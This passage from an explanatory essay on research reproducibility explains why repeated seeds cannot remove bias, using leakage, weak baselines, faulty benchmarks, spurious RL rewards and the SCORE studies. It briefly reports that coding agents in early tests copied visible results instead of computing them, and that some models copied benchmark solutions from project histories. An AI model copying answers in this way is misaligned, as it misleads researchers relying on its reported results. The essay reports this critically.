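Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model before the test. If B's training data included the solutions to 15 of the 500 tasks, and B would otherwise have solved 31% of those, memorizing all 15 would let it solve about ten more, which is its entire lead. Every seed uses the same training data, so every run benefits.

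Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning, across 17 fields including medicine, genomics and computer security. The reviews found problems in 329 papers, and all 20 reported leakage. The true number of affected papers is probably higher, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage.

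| Type | How the test score becomes too high |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test the model on the data it trained on |
| Shared preparation | They fill gaps or rebalance the data before separating training data from test data |
| Shared choice of variables | They use the test data when deciding which variables the model will see |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate variables | An input gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
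| Time | A forecasting model trains on data from after the period it has to predict |
| Dependence | Both sets contain images from the same patients, although the claim is about new patients |
| Biased test set | Researchers leave out the hard cases, such as borderline cases of autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was civil war prediction, for which political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Several papers then reported far better results from more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Of the 124 papers Kapoor and Narayanan found in a systematic search, 12 predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. They checked the text and code of these 12 for errors, and when they found one, they corrected it and reanalysed the data.

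Four of the 12 papers had errors, and these were the four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. If the errors had affected four papers at random, the chance of their being these four would have been 1 in 495. It seems most likely that leakage produced the surprising results, though Kapoor and Narayanan may have looked harder at those papers.

Three of the errors involved imputation, in which researchers replace missing values with estimates. One team imputed the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused an imputed dataset. Estimating missing values from the whole table can pass information between the training and test rows. If the table includes the outcomes, the estimates may even contain information about whether a war broke out. The fourth team used input variables that were proxies for the outcome.

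With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, by Wang, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC here is the probability that a model ranks a case of war above a case of peace.

All four papers appeared in leading journals, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. A rerun wouldn't have found them either, because it would have used the same imputed values and proxies. The shared code was still essential because it let others see how the authors had prepared the data. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

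### A baseline without a fair chance

B's lead over A also grows if A does worse than it should. The authors may have spent weeks improving B while running A with settings copied from an old paper. A would then score too low with all 40 seeds.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found this problem throughout metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar lists of numbers. This is useful for searching image collections and recognizing faces. Two classic methods are the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, where a loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Many papers reported that new methods more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss and improved on the triplet loss by nearly half.

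Many of these comparisons were unfair. A widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while the competing methods used the weaker GoogleNet. Even before any metric learning, ResNet50 found a correct match for 48.7% of the images in a standard collection of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet.

Many papers cited very low scores for the classic methods. Some of these scores seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small part of the information in each batch of images and set an important parameter of the triplet loss to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later authors copied the low scores instead of running the old methods themselves. Most papers also had no separate data for choosing settings, so their authors tuned the new methods on the test set.

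Musgrave and colleagues repeated the comparison using the same network for every method. For each method, they searched automatically for good settings over 50 rounds, using only the training classes, and then trained the network ten times with the best settings. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of test images whose closest match belonged to the right class.

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
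|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without metric learning | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss from 2006 had the highest score of all 14 methods on birds. It was 3.7 points behind the best method on cars and 3.1 points behind the best on products, so the field had made some progress, but scores had not come close to doubling. The winners on cars and products, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition research, and metric-learning papers had consistently left them out.

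The 95% margins for these scores were at most about half a point. Ten runs of a badly tuned triplet loss would probably have given a similarly narrow margin around a score that was much too low.

The problem extends beyond images. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved differential equations faster than standard numerical methods, and found that 60 of them understated how well the standard methods perform.

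### The same problem in language models

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Each paper presented a training method that seemed to improve reasoning over the baseline, which was the same model before training.

Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was well below the score from its developers or from standardized tests such as those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. In quite a few, the trained model's reported score was lower than the original model's score when the original was tested properly.

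A model can fail a math test without getting the mathematics wrong. If the scoring program looks for the answer inside a box and the model writes the correct number outside it, the model gets no credit. An unsuitable temperature or a low limit on answer length can also lower the score. Training may then teach the model to use the box, which raises the score even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts and settings could achieve the same gain without training.

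They took the scores from different publications instead of testing the models before and after training in one set-up, which weakens their comparison. A better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. Their figures are therefore good evidence that the papers had not established their reported gains, but don't show that training achieved nothing.

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did test original and trained models under matched conditions, and several of the reported gaps shrank or disappeared. They also found that published scores can be too low or too high. The model Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B had a reported score of 47.98% on one set of mathematics problems but scored 39.27% in their standardized test. On another set, its reported score was 79.29% and its standardized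 score was 85.70%. Both differences are several times B's lead.

Another common fault they describe is giving the trained model more attempts at each problem. A model with a 31% chance of solving a problem has a 52% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts. If B had two attempts at each problem and A had one, B could look better with every seed even if the two methods were identical.

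### A test that measures something else

The 500 tasks are meant to measure an ability, such as fixing software bugs, and the scoring program determines what counts as success. If its scores don't reflect that ability, B may score higher without having more of it.

SWE-bench Verified, which Bjarnason and colleagues used to measure the variation between agent runs, takes its 500 tasks from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. Its solution counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and pass only if the solution fixes the problem, while others check that the solution hasn't broken anything else.

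OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those tasks, which the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

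The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one task, the program must read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three, so models often fix the described fault and still fail. The other seven tasks had various faults.

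The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

Some models still passed faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, a task for the software Django, required a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1.

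OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about tasks in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. If B's prompts made the model recall more of this material, B could lead by ten tasks in every run without being better at repairing unfamiliar software.

The engineers used the 64 runs to decide where to look, but couldn't tell from the runs alone whether a task was hard or faulty. A test that rejects a correct solution will reject it every time, so somebody had to read the description, the solution and the test together.

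The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit also provides little evidence about the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, because those would mostly be among the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks. The best models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and, The Decoder reports, found faults in roughly 30% of the tasks and withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

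### A real improvement with the wrong explanation

Even if B does solve more tasks than A, the authors may be wrong about why. For example, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rewards a model's correct answers. If the model's scores rise, it may not be because the model learned from the information about which answers were right.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Chandak and colleagues quote gains from the same paper of 24.6 points for rewarding wrong answers and 16.4 points for rewarding only the format.

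The random reward works like a placebo in a drug trial. A researcher who trained this model with a new kind of reward and gained 20 points would have no reason to credit the new reward, however many seeds gave the same result.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO, their training method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the program makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. To prevent large jumps, it limits r, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once r leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the program ignores any reward that would push it further out. If rewards are random, the average push on a token is

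- upward when r is below 1 − ε, because the program ignores the downward pushes
- zero inside the range, because upward and downward pushes cancel
- downward when r is above 1 + ε, because the program ignores the upward pushes.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Its probability can cross either limit, so the upward and downward pushes roughly balance. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can exceed, so it never triggers the downward push and its probability rises on average. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

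Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option the starting model preferred, while a standard method without this limit did not.

In the Qwen model, this habit seems to be reasoning by writing code without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards. If these answers are more often right, accuracy rises too.

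Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave the model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

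The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 problems. It could hardly have worked the answers out, since the text often didn't say what to calculate. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it can't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on longer calculations, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined its performance.

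They conclude that spurious rewards help the model retrieve memorized answers. The completion test is convincing evidence that the model had seen many of the problems, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about the cause. The arithmetic problems have no text to interpret, and the training used a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one, so random rewards may have failed for reasons other than the absence of memorized answers.

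The apparent gain also depends on the baseline. *Spurious Rewards* reported about 49% on MATH500 for the untrained model, while other evaluations reported about 64%. A gain of 21.4 points brings the model from 49% to roughly 70%, only about six points above the higher baseline. Wu and colleagues also found that the untrained model did much better without the official chat template, the fixed markers that surround each message in a conversation. They attribute much of the apparent gain to the model learning to cope with this format.

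Later work has not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization explanation and looks for its mechanism in the model's layers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that the contamination is only in the test sets, not in the training data, and argues that the limit on r mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can make existing abilities easier to use. When two starting models were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other.

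*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. It also notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. This fits the memorization account, since the Qwen model couldn't complete any of those problems, but 30 problems is a small sample.

The claim that B leads because the model checks its own work could be wrong in the same way. Checking also makes the model write more text and gives it another chance to answer. One test would be a placebo version of B in which the model spends just as long on its work but receives a random verdict on whether its first answer was right. If this version also averages 33%, B is still better than A on these tasks, but not because of the checking.

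### One benchmark and one model family

Even if there is no leak, the comparison is fair to A, the tests are sound and the explanation is right, the claim may still be broader than the evidence. The authors tested B only with models from one family and on one benchmark, but the claim "B is better than A" includes neither limit.

Random rewards raised the scores of Qwen models, but Shao and colleagues found that they often gave no gain with Llama3 or OLMo2, two other families of open models. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect on a Llama model was small or negative. Even the version of the Qwen mathematics model already trained to follow instructions gained little. A paper based only on the original Qwen model could have reported a large, repeatable improvement and recommended the method to everyone. Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test such methods on different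 model families rather than a single standard one.

A rough calculation suggests that a lead in one family is weak evidence of a lead in another. Suppose B's true lead over A varies between families with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the authors have no other information about its average. They measured a lead of 2 points in one family, so their best guess for another is also 2 points. But both families may differ from the average, so the error in that guess has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points. The chance that A is better in the second family is then about 32%, and it would still be 32% if the authors ran 4,000 seeds instead of 40. The 3 points are assumed, and an experiment with one family can't show whether the real figure is 0.3 or 10.

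The benchmark imposes similar limits. A score on SWE-bench Verified comes from 12 Python projects, so it is weak evidence about software in other languages or work that doesn't start with a description of a fault. Kapoor and Narayanan describe, for example, models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but did worse on images from another because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced them.

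Researchers can't test every model family and every kind of task, and they don't have to if they state the claim narrowly. In the example, "B solved 2 points more than A with this model family on this benchmark" is true. But it is less useful to a reader who works with another model, so authors are often tempted to leave out the model family and the benchmark.

### Why averaging doesn't remove these errors

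Statisticians distinguish random error, which changes from run to run, from systematic error, or bias, which is the same in every run. Let θ be B's true lead over A in the sense that the claim intends. Run i of both methods gives a measured lead of

xᵢ = θ + b + εᵢ,

where b is the bias and εᵢ is the random error, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The average of n runs misses the truth by b plus the average of the random errors. If the runs are independent, the expected square of that miss is

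b² + σ²/n.

The cross term, 2b times the average random error, disappears in expectation because the random errors have mean zero. More seeds reduce σ²/n but not b², which doesn't depend on n.

Suppose B is no better than A (θ = 0) and a leak adds 2 points to B's score (b = 2). Single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 2.12. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the expression above) with and without the leak. The last column gives the chance that the 95% confidence interval includes the true lead of zero.

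| Runs of each method | Typical error without the leak | Typical error with the leak | Chance that the interval includes the truth, with the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 points | 2.92 points | 84% |
| 9 | 0.71 points | 2.12 points | 19% |
| 40 | 0.34 points | 2.03 points | less than 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2 points | 0% |

With one run, the authors' interval is wide and probably includes zero, so they are unlikely to claim much. With 40 runs, a typical interval goes from 1.3 to 2.7 points and excludes the true value. The extra seeds make the estimate slightly more accurate, but they also make the authors far more confident in a false claim.

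Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what the authors vary. In an experiment with one model family, that family's peculiarities are part of b. If the authors test 20 families chosen without regard to the result, those peculiarities differ from family to family and begin to average out. A fault that pushes every result in the same direction doesn't average out, so somebody has to find and correct it. For example, a poorly tuned A will probably do badly with all 20 families. Correcting the data reduced the AUC gap in Wang's civil-war paper from 0.14 to 0.01, which no number of seeds would have done.

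## Checks that can test the claim: new code, new analyses, new data

To find an error that every rerun repeats, a checker has to change the part of the study that contains it. If the answers to the 500 tasks leaked into B's training data, the checker can detect the leak only by testing on other tasks. If B's program has a bug, somebody has to read the program closely or write another one. The table lists six checks and shows what each one keeps and changes. A rerun passes if it reproduces the numbers, and a removal experiment passes if removing the supposed cause of B's lead makes the lead disappear. The other checks pass if B still leads A.

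| Check | What stays fixed | What changes | Rival explanations that a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code, tasks, settings and seeds | The person who runs the program | Somebody misreported the number, or the release lacks a step |
| New seeds | Code, tasks and settings | The seeds | B had a lucky run |
| Robustness check | The tasks and the question | Reasonable choices, such as the scoring rule or A's settings | The lead depends on one convenient choice |
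| Reimplementation | The tasks and the written description of B | B's code | A bug or an undescribed step produced the lead |
| Replication on new data | The claim and the two methods | The tasks | The lead depends on these 500 tasks, for example because their answers leaked |
| Removal experiment | Everything except the supposed cause | The supposed cause | Some other difference between B and A produced the lead |

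### The checks applied to A and B

The sceptical reader has already done the rerun, and runs with new seeds have shown that B's 2-point lead is too steady to be luck. Neither check tested the scoring rule, B's code, the tasks or the explanation.

As an example of a robustness check, suppose the scoring program accepts half-finished answers, which account for 14 of B's 165 solved tasks but only 3 of A's 155. Under a stricter rule, B has 151 and A has 152, so B no longer leads. Both rules may be defensible, but if a paper reports only the lenient one, readers can't see how much the result depends on it. Five such choices with two reasonable options each give 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses, and running all of them is called a multiverse analysis. If B leads in 31 of the 32, no single choice explains its lead. But these 31 results are much weaker evidence than 31 independent ones would be, because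 every analysis uses the same tasks, and a leak would help B in all of them.

A reimplementation starts from the paper's text. Suppose B's code restarts a task whenever the program crashes, A's code doesn't, and the paper never mentions restarts. Somebody who writes B from the description would leave out the restarts and might get 31% instead of the reported 33%. The 33% would still be accurate, but for a method the paper doesn't describe.

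For a replication, the checker could collect 500 problems that programmers reported after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorized their solutions, so memorization can't explain a lead on these problems. The lead could still come from a poorly tuned A if the checker copied the paper's settings, or from the restarts if the checker used the paper's code. Replication therefore doesn't replace the other checks, even though it often takes the most work.

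The removal experiment tests the authors' explanation that B wins because it checks its own work. Deleting the checking step would also reduce the time B spends on each task, so either change could explain a drop to 31%. The placebo version of B described earlier avoids this problem. If it scores only 31%, B's lead depends on the content of the check, not the extra time.

### What SCORE found in the social sciences

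No project has applied all six checks to a large sample of machine-learning papers. The closest is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme in the social and behavioural sciences funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It drew on papers published from 2009 to 2018 and measured reproducibility, robustness and replicability separately. The results appeared in April 2026.

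The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes the reproducibility results of Miske and colleagues, who looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for 24%. They then tried to repeat the original analysis for 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%.

These attempts include both reruns and reimplementations, because many authors had shared no code. When the authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced approximately and 77% precisely. When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the rates fell to 38% and 11%. The 91% is therefore the closest figure to a success rate for reruns, but it applies only to the minority of papers whose authors shared both data and code.

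To test robustness, Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 papers and recruited 457 analysts to reanalyse the original data. At least five analysts worked independently on each claim, using whatever method they thought best and reporting one main result. They produced 504 reanalyses in total.

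The team compared effect sizes using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Of the 396 reanalyses that allowed this comparison, 34% came within 0.05 of the original effect and 57% within 0.20. Conclusions agreed more often than effect sizes did, with 74% of all reanalyses reaching the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or an unclear one, and 2% finding the opposite.

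All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 papers. If every reanalysis had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22% of papers (0.74⁵). Disagreement must therefore be concentrated in some papers, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular one. Complete agreement was more common for experiments (47% of papers) than for observational studies (27%). This makes sense because an analyst of observational data has more decisions to make, such as which background variables to adjust for.

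Aczel and colleagues found no sign that weak analysts caused the disagreement. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original results about as often as the others. Most of the analysts rated themselves highly, however, so the comparison provides little evidence about beginners. The average effect fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses. The original authors may have favoured analyses with large effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured analyses with smaller ones.

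*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data the original studies had not used. Some teams collected new data and others found suitable existing data. A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. By that criterion, 55.1% of the claims succeeded. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% when each paper counts equally. In another 9.7% of papers, the result was significant in the opposite direction.

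The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Some of this drop would occur even if the original research were flawless, because the project selected only claims with positive results. This favours studies in which chance exaggerated the effect.

### Can the three rates be compared?

SCORE's figures don't support reading its results as a series of steps in which about three-quarters of papers pass reproducibility, three-quarters pass robustness and half pass replicability.

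| What the researchers tested | Sample | Criterion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 143 papers | Approximately the same result | 74% of papers |
| Reproducibility | 143 papers | Precisely the same result | 54% of papers |
| Robustness | 396 reanalyses | Effect within 0.05 of the original | 34% of reanalyses |
| Robustness | 504 reanalyses | Same conclusion | 74% of reanalyses |
| Robustness | 100 papers | Same conclusion from every analyst | 34% of papers |
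| Replicability | 164 papers | Significant in the original direction | 49% of papers |

One of the two 74% figures is a share of papers, and the other, from Aczel and colleagues, is a share of individual reanalyses. When Aczel and colleagues count papers instead, their figure is 34% if the criterion is complete agreement and 80% if it is a simple majority.

The samples differ too. Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose data they couldn't get or whose original results they tried and failed to reproduce. Their 74% therefore describes studies that had passed a reproducibility check. Tyner and colleagues didn't need the original data, but they needed a willing team and an affordable study. Of 1,500 eligible papers, they started replications for 198 and finished 164.

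Within replicability alone, the choice of criterion changes the success rate by more than the apparent gap between the checks. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, which fails a study whose effect is real but smaller than reported. SCORE defined its terms, but *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard et al., 2025) found that only 23 of 49 papers from large reproducibility projects clearly defined reproducibility.

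A separate SCORE analysis by Abatayo and colleagues combined the evidence on whether a paper that passes one check is likely to pass the others. According to the Center for Open Science, it found only weak relationships among the measures. A rerun therefore can't replace a robustness check or a replication. This result comes from studies of people, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to machine learning, where an experiment can often be repeated exactly but the test answers may be in the training data.

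### Agents that write the analysis again

SCORE needed 865 researchers. AI agents could make some of these checks routine, and the evidence so far is best for reimplementation.

Kohler and colleagues gave agents the original data from 48 papers in economics and political science, along with a description of the methods and the papers' results tables with every number blanked out. The agents had to write programs to fill in the tables without seeing the papers, their code or their results. In early versions of the test, agents could see the results and often copied them. The final version therefore included an audit of which files each agent opened and whether it had typed in numbers that no calculation produced.

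The tables contained 5,149 regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the coefficients had the right sign and more than 70% fell inside the original 95% confidence interval. The second criterion is fairly lenient, because the interval for a barely significant coefficient reaches almost to zero. An agent's estimate could therefore miss most of the original effect and still fall inside.

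Another agent looked for the causes of the mismatches by comparing the two programs behind every number that was more than 2% off. Most mismatches came from papers that described their methods incompletely, and fewer came from agents that misread or ignored the description. If B's paper left out the restarts, that is the kind of gap such a comparison would find.

A failure in this experiment gave little evidence about the original claim, because people had already rerun the code for all 48 papers and confirmed the results. Kohler and colleagues chose these papers for that reason, to measure the agents and the written descriptions. On an unchecked paper, the same mismatch could also mean that the original code has a bug. Successes call for some caution too, because the models may have been trained on these papers or their code, and an agent that partly remembers the original program isn't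 working independently.

Agents have more trouble when the work involves specialized software. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, built a benchmark called AUTOMAT from ten papers that study materials by simulation. Experts selected 85 claims and, with guidance from the original authors, wrote a procedure for reproducing each one. The agent received the claim, the paper and sometimes code or data, but not the experts' procedure. It had to work out what to compute, run the computation, and say whether the result supported the claim.

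The best of five agent set-ups succeeded on about 45 of the claims (53%). The agents did worst when they had only the paper's text, as in *RECLAIM*. They failed mainly because they left out steps, departed from the method or could not keep the programs running.

A language model graded the attempts from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as success. Experts also scored 40 of the attempts, and 80% of their scores were within one point of the model's. One point can separate failure from success, so the 53% is approximate. The original authors had helped to show how each claim could be reproduced, so the 53% doesn't mean that the other 47% of claims are doubtful.

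AUTOMAT's claims are also narrower than "B is better than A". The experts chose numerical results that are important evidence for a paper's conclusions, such as a value or an ordering that a simulation should produce. An agent that succeeds has shown that the simulation gives that result, but testing whether the real material behaves the same way would take a laboratory experiment.

### Matching numbers and supported conclusions

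A reproduction can match a paper's numbers without supporting its conclusion, or the reverse. Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the two separately in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*. FABRIC is a network of research computers at 35 sites that scientists can configure for their own experiments. An AI agent did most of the technical work there, and a researcher supervised it and checked the results.

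After comparing the numbers, the team rated each conclusion from the original paper. A conclusion was *supported* if the new evidence independently confirmed it, even if the values differed; *partially supported* if the evidence favored it but important data were missing; and *not supported* if the evidence contradicted it after allowing for expected variation.

Four of the papers were about congestion control, the rules by which computers decide how fast to send data over a shared connection. In one of them, Datta and Fund had concluded that a method called BBRv1 helps most when network equipment has small buffers, which hold little waiting data. Thareja and colleagues ran 1,273 tests with BBRv1 and an older method, CUBIC. With small buffers, BBRv1 was faster in 37 of 64 comparable scenarios, by as much as ten times. With large buffers, the two were about equal. Several of the advantages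 were larger than in the original data, so they would have counted as mismatches under a strict tolerance. The team rated the conclusion as supported, which seems right, because it was about when BBRv1 helps and the new data showed the same pattern.

For another paper, on BBRv2, the agent rebuilt the experiment and made all the planned measurements. But the results labelled BBRv2 came from an operating system that the team treats as a stand-in for the later BBRv3, so even a perfect numerical match would not have confirmed anything about BBRv2. A checker who looked only at the output files could easily have missed this. The team rated the paper partly supported and warned against citing the run as confirmation.

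Rating conclusions requires judgement, and raters can be generous. Another case study repeated an experiment on how fast a molecular simulation runs as more processors share the work. The original used GPUs, while the FABRIC cluster had only ordinary processors and ran much smaller simulations. Thareja and colleagues report that the original conclusions about scaling held. That is reasonable for the general finding that communication between processors limits the speed. But a cluster without GPUs can hardly test the original paper's further conclusion that one GPU software package scales better than another because it moves less data to and from the GPU.

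For the networking and simulation papers, the team that ran the experiments also extracted the conclusions and rated them. An independent rater would help, and so would a rating rule written in advance. For A and B, the rule could be that "B is better" is supported if the 95% interval for B's lead is entirely above zero, contradicted if it is entirely below, and unresolved if it includes zero.

### Shared code and shared errors

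In all these checks, the checker must decide how much to rely on the authors' code. The machine-learning researchers Raff and Farris argued in 2023 that sharing code can spread errors and weaken written descriptions.

Suppose 20 groups download B's code, run it on their own tasks and find that B wins. If the code contains the undisclosed restarts, all 20 results share the same error, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Something similar happened in metric learning, where successive papers repeated weak scores that seem to come from one faulty implementation.

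Method descriptions can be less complete when everyone runs the code, because authors have less reason to write them in full and readers are less likely to notice what is missing. The incomplete descriptions that Kohler and colleagues found fit this worry, but they don't establish that sharing code was the cause, since all 48 papers came with code and there was no comparison group.

Some of the damage comes from how researchers share code. Wolter and Veeramacheneni, in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, point out that when people copy code between projects, someone has to fix each bug separately in every copy. They recommend publishing code as an installable package with automatic tests, so that one correction can reach everyone who updates. Only about a quarter of the code releases they found for ICML 2024 papers were packaged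 this way. Packaging makes a known bug easier to fix, but a popular package also spreads an undiscovered bug further than copying would.

The best reply to Raff and Farris is that without the code, nobody can find out why two implementations disagree. If a new version of B scores 31% and the original scored 33%, the cause could be a bug in either program, a detail missing from the paper or a different reading of an ambiguous sentence. With both programs, the checker can run them on the same task and look for the first step at which they differ. Kohler and colleagues needed the original code to make this comparison and diagnose the incomplete descriptions.

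The two positions are compatible if the checker waits to read the original code. The checker can first write the new program, B, from the paper alone, record the result, and open the original code only if the results disagree. This keeps B independent and still lets the checker use the original code to explain a discrepancy. It takes discipline, because a programmer who is stuck will want to look.

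### When a replication fails

Suppose a checker tests A and B on 500 new tasks and finds no significant lead. The claim may be false, but Tyner and colleagues name three other possible explanations that apply to any field: chance may have hidden a real effect, the new study may differ from the old one in a way that nobody recognized as important, or the replicators may have made a mistake.

Of the reasons a replication can fail, chance is the easiest to calculate. In the earlier example, with nine runs of each method on 500 tasks, the standard error of B's lead was 0.96 points. If B is truly 2 points better, the replication will fail to find a significant lead about 45% of the time. If the true lead is only 1 point, it will fail 82% of the time. Published leads tend to be too large, so replicators should plan for a smaller one than the paper reports.

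The next table uses Bayes' rule as before, with illustrative numbers. The claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, B leads by 2 points, and if it is false, the methods are equal and B comes out significantly ahead 2.5% of the time.

| Replication | Chance of failure if the claim is true | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 runs of each method on 500 new tasks | 45% | 96% | 32% |
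| 8 runs of each method on 1,000 new tasks | 20% | 97% | 17% |
| Unlimited runs and tasks, but one replication in five has a fault that hides the lead | 20% | 97% | 17% |

A successful replication raises the chance that the claim is true to about 96%, whereas a matching rerun raised it from 50% to 51%. A failure in the first row leaves that chance at 32%, almost the same as after a failed rerun. Failures across more tasks lower it further, but if replications sometimes go wrong, as in the last row, no amount of computing can push it below 17%, because more computing doesn't resolve doubt about the design.

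These numbers don't account for the possibility that a successful replication is misleading. Tyner and colleagues warn that the original study and the replication may share a faulty measure or another flaw, in which case a misleading result will replicate. For example, B's lead over A would replicate if A were poorly tuned in both studies.

Unrecognized differences are harder to handle than chance, because every replication differs from the original somehow. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that showed people material about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or leaders in general, which may be unclear from the original paper. For the same reason, a checker who tests B with a newer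 model may be testing a different claim.

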